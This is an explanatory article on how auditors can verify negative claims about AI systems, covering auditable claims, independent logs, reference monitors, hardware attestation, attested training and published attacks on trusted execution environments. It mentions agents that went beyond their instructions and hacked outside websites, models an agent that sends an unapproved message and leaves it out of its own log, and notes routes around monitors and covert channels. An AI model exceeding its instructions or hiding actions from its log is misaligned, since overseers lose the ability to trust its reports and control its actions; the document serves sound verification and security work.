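# Proving what an AI system did not access or transmit

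## What would count as proof that an AI system did not do something?

Companies that build or run AI systems often make negative claims, which are statements that something did not happen within a stated scope and period. A company may promise that no data leaves the system, for instance that a hospital's assistant keeps patients' records on the hospital's own machines. It may promise that an AI agent (a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as email or a database) made no tool call without permission. The company may also promise that it did not train a model on certain data, such as a customer's documents or a novelist's books. The operator (the company or team that runs the system) makes the claim, and an auditor, who may be a regulator, an appointed inspector, a customer or a researcher, wants to check it from outside.

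Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in its commercial terms that it "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tells business customers on a privacy page updated in January 2026 that it does not train on their data by default. Some large customers want more than these statements and have begun to demand assurances about how AI companies handle their data, or to limit which models their staff may use and for which tasks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* (2026).

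In September 2026, Anthropic alleged in a report that two Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had passed sensitive user data to Claude. China's internet regulator was investigating the allegation that month, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* (2026). The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed the same month that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers. It gave no details, but the companies had recently disclosed cases of agents going beyond their instructions and hacking outside websites, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) uses "verification" to mean the ability to check claims about how AI systems are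 made and how they behave, and lists the verification of training data and verifiable audits as open problems.

The difficulty is partly logical. A negative claim covers every event in its scope, so a single exception refutes it. To support it, an auditor needs evidence that would have shown an exception if there had been one, and a search that turned up nothing is only as good as the search. Computer security ran into this early. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, discussed "tiger teams", groups of experts who try to break into a system to test it. A team that gets in has found a flaw. If a team fails, Anderson wrote, all anyone can conclude is that "the security state of the system is unknown". (No known team had failed so far, the report added.)

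### Claims that an auditor can check

Before asking what evidence would support a claim, an auditor has to know exactly what the claim is. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy, including its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that the check requires, which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers;
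- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict.

The operator and the auditor fix all four before anyone looks at a record. "Our agent is safe" fails the definition at once.

Zhao and colleagues wrote the definition for agents, but it also applies to the other claims. To make the claim "no customer data left this system in March" auditable, the operator would have to state which version of which policy defines customer data, where the system's boundary is, which connections across that boundary count, whose logs of those connections the auditor will get, and what pattern in the logs would count as a breach. The sentences from Anthropic and OpenAI quoted above do not meet this standard, since neither names a record or the party who keeps it. A contract term can give a customer grounds to sue if the promise turns out to be false, but it does not help the customer find out whether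 it is false.

The definition comes from ordinary auditing. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial statements, practitioners check before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the evidence. Zhao and colleagues keep that structure but drop much of the rest, including sampling and materiality (how large an error must be before it matters). The result is stricter than a normal audit opinion, because one unapproved email among a million disproves a claim that a person approved every email.

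The decision rule has three possible verdicts. A claim is *contradicted* when the records establish that an authenticated action within its scope violated the policy. It is *supported* when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions conforms. In every other case it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it. When the violation is itself an absence, such as a missing approval, the auditor can return "contradicted" only if the record of approvals is complete for the period, because otherwise the approval may have been given and the file lost.

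### Why the operator's own log is not enough

Most operators who want to show what an agent did will offer its log. Zhao and colleagues prove that a log written only by the audited party, however detailed, can never support a claim that the agent did not do something.

The proof rests on a simple model. The audited party consists of the agent and the team that runs it. This party writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out actions, but it never records one it did not take. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by other people, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. When an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the model assumes that the account holder gave it. A decision rule is *sound* if, using only the records it reads, it returns "supported" only when the claim is true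 and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

Now suppose the policy requires a grant, meaning a recorded permission, for every message the agent sends, and the claim is that every message had one. Here are two histories:

- The agent sends messages *a* and *b*, each with a valid grant. The log lists *a* and *b*.
- The agent sends *a* and *b* with valid grants, and also sends *c* without one. It omits *c*. The log lists *a* and *b*.

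The log is the same whether or not the agent sent *c*, so a rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent *c*, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it did not, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable". Better analysis or a longer log does not help, because any log that the audited party alone writes is also consistent with a history that contains one more omitted violation.

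A record written by something other than the agent helps. If the messages pass through an independent gateway, its record contains *c*. That entry shows that the agent sent *c*, but not whether anyone had allowed it. If a complete, independent log of grants has no entry for *c*, the two records together contradict the claim that the agent sent only permitted messages. If the gateway's record contains only *a* and *b*, and each has a matching grant, the records support the claim, provided that no message could have bypassed the gateway. The theorems in the paper specify what support requires, but they do not establish that every second record provides it.

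Refuting a negative claim and supporting it require different evidence. An auditor can refute the claim about grants with one authenticated message and a complete list of grants, even if half the other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs records that would have shown any violation.

The assumption that log entries are not fabricated looks generous to operators. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a study of what the record of a decision must contain, cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues falsifying records or adjusting their timing and content. Dropping the assumption would make it even harder for an operator's log to support the claim that a system did not do something, because more histories would fit the same entries. An entry in the agent's own log could also no longer refute that claim, because it would not prove that the action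 took place.

The assumption that writers are independent needs more care. In the model, a gateway counts as independent if a different team runs it, even if that team works for the same company. This is reasonable when the worry is a careless engineering group or a misbehaving agent. It gives much less assurance to a regulator who doubts the company as a whole and would want a writer outside it, perhaps a hosting provider or a network carrier. Zhao and colleagues support their method with proofs and a constructed example about a firm's emails in March, but they have not tried it on a running agent.

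### Integrity and completeness

Operators sometimes respond to worries about logs by pointing to "tamper-proof" records, which rely on standard cryptographic tools. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. A *signature* is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce for given data, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A *commitment* is a published value, usually a hash, that fixes some data or a model without revealing it, so that others can detect a later change.

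An operator can chain a log by including in each entry a hash of the entry before it. Editing an old entry then breaks the chain from that point on. The operator could still recompute every later hash, so someone else has to hold a *checkpoint*, a copy of the chain's latest hash on a given date.

These measures protect the *integrity* of the log, which means that nobody has changed the entries since the operator wrote them, or at least since the checkpoint. They don't establish *completeness*, which means that the operator recorded every event of the stated kind. If the agent never logged message *c*, the signed entries for *a* and *b* still verify, and so does the checkpoint of those entries. Financial auditors have long treated completeness separately. ISA 315, an auditing standard, distinguishes it from *occurrence*, which means that the recorded events really happened. Auditors test completeness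 by starting from an outside source, such as a supplier's confirmation, and tracing it into the company's books.

Whether a recorded event occurred is a separate problem, because a false entry can have a valid signature. Brandes ran an automatic format check on a set of synthetic decision records. The check rejected every record from which Brandes had deleted a required field, but it accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the scope were all empty. Brandes argues that no check on the record alone can establish that what it states is true.

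A developer who publishes a commitment to a training set cannot quietly replace that set later, but the commitment does not show that the developer trained the model on that set and nothing else.

### Routes to support

An operator can still support a negative claim. It can have someone else keep a complete record, build the system so that the forbidden act cannot happen, or let the auditor repeat a computation whose result would have been different if the act had taken place.

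**A complete independent record** is the most familiar of these, and the standard example is the record kept by a gateway. The auditor checks the operator's log and the gateway's record against each other. An entry found only in the gateway's record suggests that the log omitted something. If an entry is found only in the log, the event may never have happened, or it may have bypassed the gateway. The comparison cannot reveal an action missing from both. A record that captures every action can show that the agent sent a certain file to a certain address, but according to Zhao and colleagues, it cannot establish that the agent followed a rule such as "discloses no identifying information", because that depends on what the message means. A message that looks harmless may also carry data through a covert channel, which is something not meant to carry data, such as timing or word choice.

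**Building the system so that the act is impossible** goes back to Anderson's 1972 report. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that one of them might be hostile. The report proposed a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

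These requirements are hard to meet together, as the report showed with GCOS III, a mainframe operating system of the time. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran in a mode that suspended this check, so some accesses went unchecked. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to test completely. A large language model is also too large to be the monitor. It has to be the untrusted part, with a small conventional program controlling its access to tools.

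Which policies can such a monitor enforce? Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out an answer for mechanisms that watch a program run, step by step, and stop it when it is about to break the rules. Such a mechanism sees one run. It has no access to the future or to the runs that might have happened instead. It can therefore enforce a policy only if the policy amounts to a test *p* that each run passes or fails by itself:

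*P*(Π) holds exactly when *p*(σ) holds for every run σ in Π,

where Π is the set of all runs the program can produce. Two more conditions follow from the monitor's ignorance of the future. If a finite run fails the test, no continuation may repair it, since the program might stop right there. And every run that fails must already have failed after some finite number of steps, or the monitor would never get to act. Computer scientists call policies that meet these conditions *safety properties*. Informally, they require that some definite bad thing never happens.

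Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "has not read" and "has read". It switches to the second at the first file read, and stops the program if it then tries to send anything. A monitor can enforce rules about who may perform which operation in the same way, so it can make the claim "the agent made no unauthorized tool call" true.

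If "no customer data left" means that no *information* about the data left, whether it is true depends on what the agent would have done with different data, as well as on what it did. Suppose an agent that has read a patient's file sends a colleague the message "let's meet at three". If it would have sent the same message whatever the file contained, nothing leaked. If it picks three o'clock for one diagnosis and four o'clock for another, the message reveals the diagnosis. The run is the same in both cases, so an auditor couldn't tell them apart even with a perfect log of it. Information flow is therefore not a safety property, and no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly the policy that no information leaves.

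The way around this is to enforce a stricter rule. A system that sends nothing after reading a file leaks nothing through its messages. But a stricter rule also blocks harmless behaviour, and the extreme version ensures safety by not letting the system run. Later theory relaxed Schneider's assumption that a monitor can only halt the program. *What Can Be Enforced? (2026)*, which applies this work to agents that use tools, describes monitors that can enforce more because they can also suppress an action or put it back later. It also distinguishes actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe. Observing an action gives an auditor a record of it but does not make it impossible.

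Schneider also warns that the rule about reading and sending works only if "send" covers every way of sending, and there may be many, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". Current designs for AI agents have the same problem. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems (2026)* presents a reference monitor that sits where the agent invokes its tools. It checks calls to the model, messages between agents and tool calls, whereas older monitors checked machine instructions or requests to the operating system. This makes a rule about approvals far easier to write, but the monitor does not check a network connection that a permitted tool opens on its own, because that happens at a lower level. *From Intent to Execution Grant (2026)*, a proposal for authorizing high-risk AI actions, states that sending every action through the check and excluding other paths "remain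 deployment assumptions".

An auditor who accepts the design still has to know that the operator ran it, unchanged, throughout the period. One way to establish this may be attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about what software it has loaded.

**Recomputation** is best suited to claims about training. The developer commits to a training set, a training program and the finished model, and the auditor runs the program on that set. If this produces the same model, the committed data was enough to produce it, and a run with extra documents would almost certainly have produced a different one. The auditor does not need a log of everything the developer's machines read, so omitted entries do not pose the same problem.

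The computation has to be repeatable closely enough that ordinary variation between runs would not explain a mismatch, and repeating a large training run in full costs about as much as the original. Reuel and colleagues list "proof of learning", which means showing that a model came from a stated training process, as an open problem. Even after a perfect match, the auditor has to search the committed set for the disputed material, which may appear there in translation or paraphrase. A match for one model also doesn't show whether the developer used the same material to train another.

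## What does a hardware attestation show?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the machine's operating system and administrator. Software inside it can work on data that the machine's owner cannot read. In most products the processor encrypts the TEE's memory. The owner can still switch the machine off, so a TEE does not guarantee that a service will keep running. Newer products hold a *confidential virtual machine*, a complete virtual computer with its own operating system, while the older Intel SGX holds a single program.

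Isolation alone does not help an auditor, who cannot tell from outside what software a TEE contains, or whether there is a TEE at all. Attestation addresses this by having the hardware sign a statement that reports a *measurement*, a hash of the software loaded into the TEE. The auditor checks this statement remotely.

### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose a hospital's records assistant runs in a confidential virtual machine at a cloud company, and an auditor wants to know which software it is running. The machine uses Intel TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of confidential computing in public clouds, describe the process in roughly these steps:

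1. The cloud company's hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, loads the assistant's software. The auditor doesn't have to trust the hypervisor here, because different software would give a different measurement.
2. Before the virtual machine starts, Intel's TDX module, which runs in a protected mode of the processor, hashes the machine's initial contents and stores the result in a register. As the machine boots, its firmware can record hashes of the operating system and the boot settings in further registers.
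3. The auditor sends a *nonce*, a random number chosen for this one check.
4. The virtual machine passes the nonce to the TDX module, which produces a report containing the nonce and the measurements. A small Intel program in an SGX TEE on the same machine checks that nobody has altered the report, then signs it with the *attestation key*, the secret key for signing attestations.
5. The auditor checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates. Intel's certificate authority vouches for a key belonging to that platform, and the platform's key vouches for the attestation key.
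6. The auditor checks that the nonce is the one sent, and compares the measurements with those of the software that should be running.

Software cannot write to the boot registers directly. It can only extend them:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m),

where *m* is the hash of the component about to start, H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The final value depends on every *m* in order, so a component that starts late cannot erase the record of an earlier one. But each layer measures the next, and if the firmware is malicious, it can record a false hash for the operating system.

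The nonce prevents the operator from sending an old report. But *RFC 9334*, a description of attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), points out that a matching nonce shows only that the machine signed the report after the auditor chose the number. The report's measurements may date from the last boot, and the machine's state may change just after it signs.

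The same document names the roles in an attestation:

- the *attester* is the machine that produces the evidence;
- the *endorser*, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the machine's ability to measure and sign;
- the *reference value provider* supplies the expected measurements;
- the *verifier* checks the evidence against them;
- the *relying party* acts on the verifier's result, as the hospital does when it decides whether to send its records.

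One organization can hold several of these roles, so an auditor needs to identify who holds each. If the operator supplies the reference values, a match shows only that the machine runs what the operator says it should run. A manufacturer's endorsement does not remove this limitation. Intel's infrastructure establishes that a report came from a genuine Intel platform, but customers have to judge the contents themselves, according to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026).

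### What five products isolate and measure

The main products differ in how much software they enclose and how much of it they measure. The comparison below draws on Eisoldt and colleagues and on three works described later in this section: *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) for SGX, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) for Nitro Enclaves, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) for Nvidia.

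| Product | What it isolates | What it measures | Whom the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One program | The program's initial memory; the report also identifies the key that signed the program | Intel |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Initial configuration and firmware, then the operating system and boot settings if the firmware records them | Intel, and the supplier of any measured software that outsiders cannot rebuild |
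| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Initial memory, which often holds only the virtual firmware | AMD, and in the cloud services surveyed, the cloud provider |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A small virtual machine without persistent storage | Firmware and the enclave's software image | Amazon, which is both hardware vendor and cloud provider |
| Nvidia GPU confidential computing | The GPU's protected memory and its traffic with a confidential virtual machine | The GPU's firmware and configuration | Nvidia, and the maker of the processor that holds the virtual machine |

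The table describes what the hardware can do, but a cloud service may offer less. In March 2025, Eisoldt and colleagues found that every major cloud provider kept control of critical parts of the software that customers had to trust. On Microsoft Azure's AMD machines, a closed-source Microsoft layer sat between the customer's system and the hardware. Customers could obtain measurements of this layer and the firmware but could not rebuild either one to check the measurements. The layer also requested the attestation report once, at loading, and stored it, so customers could not include a fresh nonce in the report.

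Amazon's AMD machines accepted a nonce, and customers could reproduce the measurement because the firmware was open source. But the measurement covered only the firmware. Amazon's tools modified the operating system image before launch, and customers could not retrieve the modified version. An auditor of a service on such a machine could therefore establish which firmware started the machine, but not which assistant was running.

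This is a limit of those services at that date, not of the hardware. *C8s* (2026) describes a design for AMD and Intel machines in which the signed measurement covers the firmware, the operating system and the application the customer deploys.

Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own attestation. Nvidia's version works only alongside a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. Gu and colleagues, who studied it on the H100 chip, explain that Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU derives an attestation key from this secret key and measurements of its firmware, and five certificates link the attestation key to Nvidia's root. The attestation report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware. Software in the virtual machine downloads the expected values from Nvidia, compares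 them with the report, and checks with another Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked.

Nvidia is both the endorser and the reference value provider. Most of the system is closed source, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of it from patents and intercepted messages. A passing GPU report means the chip is genuine and runs firmware that Nvidia approves. It doesn't identify the AI model on the GPU, so evidence of the model's identity has to come from the virtual machine.

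Gu and colleagues could attach only one GPU to each confidential virtual machine, and the largest models need more than one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia's newer Blackwell hardware also encrypts the links between GPUs.

### From measured code to a negative claim

If every check passes, the auditor knows that a genuine TEE loaded software with a certain hash. The hash alone does not show what that software does, so it cannot establish a negative claim such as "the assistant sends patients' records to nobody outside the hospital". The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) says that a software hash is meaningful only when someone ties it to something real, such as an audit.

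The auditor first needs the source code, because a hash identifies a program but doesn't show how it works.

The auditor also has to know that this source code produced the measured program. The standard check is a *reproducible build*, in which anyone who compiles the source gets a bit-for-bit identical file, and so the same hash. Ordinary builds often differ, because compilers may insert the date or a folder name, and a library may have changed since the developer last used it. The developer has to set the date, folder name and library versions in advance and publish the build instructions. Without a reproducible build, the auditor is relying on someone's word that the published code is the code in the TEE.

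What remains is a review showing that no path through the code performs the forbidden act. The whole argument then has this form:

- The attestation shows that the TEE loaded program *B*.
- The review shows that, for every input *x*, *B* does not perform the forbidden act when it runs on *x*.
- Therefore this run of *B* did not perform the act, whatever its inputs were.

A report about code can support a negative claim without a complete log. The auditor doesn't need to know which questions the hospital's staff asked in March, because the review of the code covers every question they could have asked.

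The second premise is the hardest to establish. A confidential virtual machine usually contains a modern operating system with millions of lines of code, far more than the system Anderson judged too large to test completely. Reviewers have a better chance of establishing the premise if all outgoing traffic must pass through a small reference monitor, because they can then concentrate on the monitor and on whatever stops the rest of the software from bypassing it.

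If the TEE contains a language model, nobody can determine from its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) every tool call it might attempt. The review therefore has to show that the monitor blocks any forbidden call, whatever the model produces. Even then, the permitted messages could still reveal something about a diagnosis.

Few customers could afford such a review. The Trusted Computing Group suggests that a vendor could pay for one audit that all its customers rely on, or publish its programs for anyone to inspect and list them in a *transparency log*, a public record that the vendor cannot change without being detected. The log makes it hard to hide a malicious version after deploying it, but does not guarantee that anyone inspected the listed versions. For a claim about March, an auditor would want a review of every version that could have run that month.

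### What the report leaves out

An attestation describes one TEE on one machine. The operator could send the same records to a second server without a TEE, and the first server's attestation would still be true. The attestation may not identify the machine. On AMD processors it can include an identifier for the chip, but cloud providers can instead use a key that identifies only the provider.

The records may also exist outside the TEE. A web server that forwards them to the TEE, for example, can keep a copy, and the attestation would not reveal it. Designers can guard against this by having the software in the TEE generate a key pair and include the public key, or its hash, in the signed report. The hospital checks the report and encrypts its records with that public key. Other machines can then store or forward the encrypted records but can't read them, provided that the secret key never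 leaves the TEE. This protects only the copies that the hospital sends in this way, not records that the operator obtained earlier or from someone else.

An attestation also does not cover events before launch. One made in April does not show what the machine ran in March, and two valid attestations a week apart do not show what it ran in between. Binding keys to the TEE also helps here, because it ties each message encrypted or signed with those keys to the measured software. An auditor can then account for those messages, but not for the rest of what the operator's machines did that week.

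Software can also load new material after the hardware has measured the software. The Python interpreter, for example, has the same hash whatever program it runs. If the measured software downloads a script, a plug-in or a model, the measurement stays the same unless the software hashes the new material and adds that hash to the report. The review therefore has to cover what the software may load and how it checks that material.

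The measured code may contain bugs. If an attacker exploits one after launch and takes control of the program, the launch measurement still matches. Attestation also depends on the attestation key staying secret. Anyone who extracts the key can forge a report for any software, and researchers have extracted such keys from SGX.

### Testing a model that neither side will hand over

Some researchers have used attestation to support claims about AI models. In safety testing, a developer may not want to give its model to an auditor, and the auditor may not want to reveal the test questions because the developer could train the model to pass. Schnabl and colleagues' protocol puts both the model and the questions into a TEE.

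The TEE starts from a public software image, generates a pair of keys, and attests to the image and the public key. The developer and the auditor each check this attestation. The developer then encrypts the model for the TEE, and the auditor encrypts the test program and its questions. The software inside the TEE hashes everything it has received, runs the test, and releases a single overall result. It also publishes an attestation that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. In an optional earlier step, a TEE compresses the model and attests that the compressed version came from the original.

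When a member of the public later uses the model, another TEE loads it and compares its hash with the published one. If the hashes differ, the TEE stops. If they match, each reply comes with an attestation linking it to the tested model and its score. The attestation supports the claim that the developer did not swap in an untested model to produce that reply. It does not cover replies without an attestation.

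Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model from Meta, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model in the enclave scored 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. The compressed model scored 48.6% and 52.6% on two ordinary servers, so the enclave does not seem to have made the answers worse.

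Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a comparable ordinary server and $0.12 on the GPU. By these prices, which come from the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the figure as 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the ordinary server. The enclave was also about 110 times slower than the GPU. Most of this overhead comes from having to run the language model without a GPU in Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with confidential computing to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

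The prototype also requires everyone to trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several vendors' hardware, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. But this would put the model and the questions in several TEEs, and a flaw in any one of them could leak both.

### Attesting how a developer trained a model

Laminator, the system that Duddu and colleagues built on Intel SGX, attests to facts about a model or its training data without revealing either. A program called a measurer runs a task such as training inside the TEE and hashes the inputs and outputs. The hardware then signs the hashes together with the measurement of the program. A verifier can conclude that this program produced this model from this dataset.

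The tests used small models that classify census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. The largest had 14.7 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than a modern language model has. Attestation added at most 0.32% to training time. It added between 39% and 3,955% to the time for a single answer, because a hardware signature took around 30 milliseconds and the smallest model needed less than one millisecond to answer.

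Duddu and colleagues propose a faster method, in which the hardware attests once to a signing key and the program signs each answer with that key. They report that this reduces the overhead to between 0.17% and 1.17%, but those numbers appear to be ratios mislabelled as percentages. In the smallest case, their table lists 0.88 milliseconds of extra work on a task of 0.75 milliseconds, which is 117%. The true range would therefore be about 17% to 117%, still far less than the overhead of a hardware signature for every answer.

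An attestation guarantees which computation took place, but not that the computation was correct. For example, a developer can attest that it trained a model with a certain privacy technique even if its code for that technique is faulty.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to language models, using Intel TDX and an Nvidia H100. The main obstacle was that a large training dataset doesn't fit in the TEE's memory, so it stays on a disk that the operator controls. If the TEE hashed the dataset only once, before training, the operator could replace records afterward. PAL\*M instead hashes each record when the training program reads it.

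Training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would come out differently each time. PAL\*M uses a *multiset hash*, which does not depend on order:

MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b),

where *M* is the collection of records read, *b* is a record, M_b is the number of times the program read it, and *h* turns a record into a number in a large finite field. Since multiplication gives the same product in any order, so does the hash. That creates a new weakness, because the operator could supply record 7 when the program asks for record 3, and record 3 when it asks for record 7. To detect this, PAL\*M hashes each record together with the position that the program requested.

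Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, on a collection of books. Hashing each record from disk raised the training time from 401 to 425 minutes. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) took at most about 2% longer for three models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. The relative slowdown was greater for operations that need less computation. Computing statistics over the whole book collection took 577 minutes instead of 332, though a developer has to do this only once per dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, proof of a single answer took 43 seconds instead of 15, and a conversation of 50 questions took 256 seconds instead of 227.

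An attested proof of training can support the claim that a training run used no data outside a given dataset, if a review shows that the measured program reads only the dataset it hashes. The auditor still has to search that dataset for the disputed material, as with recomputation. With fine-tuning, the proof identifies the starting model but not the data used to train it, so the developer would need a further proof for each earlier stage. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe such chains of proofs.

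They have not yet shown how to produce such a proof for training spread across many machines, which is how developers train their largest models. Duddu's slides on both systems, *Towards Verifiable ML Properties using Trusted Hardware*, list monitoring agents' tool use as future work.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked PAL\*M's protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The check confirmed that an operator who controls the host's software and disk cannot forge or replay a proof without detection. This result assumes that the hardware is secure. Their threat model excludes physical attacks, such as tampering with the connection between the processor and its memory, and leaves side channels (leaks through timing and similar effects) to other defences.

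## How have SGX and similar systems been broken?

The proof that nobody could forge a PAL\*M report assumed that the hardware was secure. Every attestation depends on the same assumption, and since 2018 researchers have broken it many times. The published attacks defeat one or more of four guarantees:

- *secrecy of memory*: nobody outside the TEE can read its data;
- *correctness of memory*: nobody outside the TEE can change its data or put back an older version;
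- *secrecy of the attestation key*: only genuine hardware can sign a report;
- *the link between report and machine*: the report describes the machine at the other end of the user's connection.

Breaking one of a TEE's guarantees often breaks another. For example, if a TEE's memory holds the attestation key, anyone who can read that memory can steal the key.

The attacks also differ in the access they need. Some need only control of the host's software, meaning the hypervisor and sometimes the BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine). A cloud company has this control over its own servers, and so would an intruder who took over the company's management systems. Other attacks also require someone to open the server, usually to fit an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and its memory.

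### SGX from 2018 to 2023

In *Foreshadow* (2018), Van Bulck and colleagues exploited speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it has finished checking whether they are allowed. Software on the host could use the traces these instructions left to read SGX memory. The team recovered an attestation key from Intel's report-signing program. In response, Intel released new microcode (replaceable low-level code inside the processor) and gave updated machines new attestation keys.

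*Plundervolt* (2019), by Murdock and colleagues, showed that software with administrator rights could cause arithmetic errors in SGX programs by lowering the processor's voltage. The team used the wrong results to work out cryptographic keys. Intel's updates disabled the voltage control, and users can check through attestation whether a machine has it disabled.

*ÆPIC Leak* (Borrello and colleagues, 2022) described a simpler flaw. It let an administrator read leftover data from inside the processor, and the team used it to extract SGX attestation keys within seconds. Intel issued new microcode and updated its SGX software. Moghimi's *Downfall* (2023) showed that an ordinary program could read data belonging to other programs on the same processor core, including SGX programs. Intel's microcode fix slowed some workloads by up to half.

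Intel could patch all four because each exploited a mistake or an unsafe feature in particular processors. The interposer attacks published since 2025 exploit the design of memory encryption itself, which is much harder to change.

### What server memory encryption leaves out

The first SGX processors protected only about 128 megabytes of memory. For each block of that memory, the processor kept a counter that changed with every write. It protected the counters with a tree of check values, and the root of the tree never left the chip. If someone put an old block back into memory, the check failed. This gave the memory *freshness*, which means a read always returns the value most recently written to that address.

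Cloud servers need to protect far more memory. A terabyte contains about 16 billion blocks of 64 bytes. An eight-byte counter for each block would take up 125 gigabytes, too much to keep on the chip, and the processor would have to fetch and check several extra values for many of its reads. Intel TDX, the newer "Scalable SGX" for servers, and AMD SEV-SNP all do without the counters. In simplified form, they encrypt each block as

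C = E_k(a, P),

where *P* is the data, *a* is its address, *k* is the secret key and *C* is what the memory chips store.

Nothing in this formula changes over time, so the same data at the same address always produces the same *C*. Anyone who can see the encrypted memory can therefore tell when a value repeats and use this to test guesses about the data.

An old *C* also remains valid indefinitely. If someone prevents a new value from reaching memory, the processor later reads the old one and decrypts it without error. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. The processor can confirm that the memory is encrypted but can't tell whether it is current.

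TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode stores a check value with each block, which catches blocks altered at random. It does not restore freshness, because an old block still matches its old check value. Adding freshness would mean changing how the processor handles memory, which a firmware update cannot do for chips already in use.

### Secrecy of memory

A malicious hypervisor can sometimes read a confidential virtual machine's secrets without physical tampering with the server. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) describes an attack in which the hypervisor exploited repetition in AMD's encrypted memory to recover kernel data, cryptographic keys and users' passwords, and to take over a web session. AMD's ciphertext hiding option stops the hypervisor from reading the encrypted memory, which the attack relies on, but it does not hide the signals on the wires between the processor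 and the memory chips.

*SKYFALL*, which researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published in November 2026, describes how software that controls the host can recover data that a confidential virtual machine leaves in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. The attack does not depend on memory encryption. It builds on Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of flaws that AMD disclosed in its processors in July 2025, which leak data through the timing of instructions. AMD's earlier fixes had not covered every case of data left in the cache.

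*New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the researchers recovered the contents of a virtual machine's registers and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they changed the test machine's operating system so that it paused while the key was in the registers. A real attacker could not make that change to a customer's system, but the researchers say an existing technique for running a virtual machine step by step would achieve the same result. A stolen disk key would let the host read everything on that disk, including records the software never sent anywhere.

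Other leaks come from patterns of activity. *TDXRay* used software on the host to trace which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine accessed, down to single cache lines (typically 64 bytes). The trace does not contain the data, but if a program looks up different addresses for different inputs, the trace can reveal something about those inputs. AMD reviewed the work for its own products, and its *TDXRay* notice classed the techniques as known, documented and outside what SEV-SNP promises to prevent. AMD therefore leaves preventing these leaks to the people who write the software in the virtual machine.

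### Correctness of memory

An attacker who can change a TEE's memory can often do more than one who can only read it, because the protected memory also holds the settings that keep the host out.

AMD's server chips contain a separate security processor that sets up SEV-SNP and signs the attestation reports. During startup, it fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. This table and the settings of each confidential virtual machine are stored in ordinary memory. If the host can corrupt either one, it can bypass the access rules while the encryption still works normally.

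Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published five attacks on this arrangement. All five exploited how the security processor communicates with memory, and none needed physical access.

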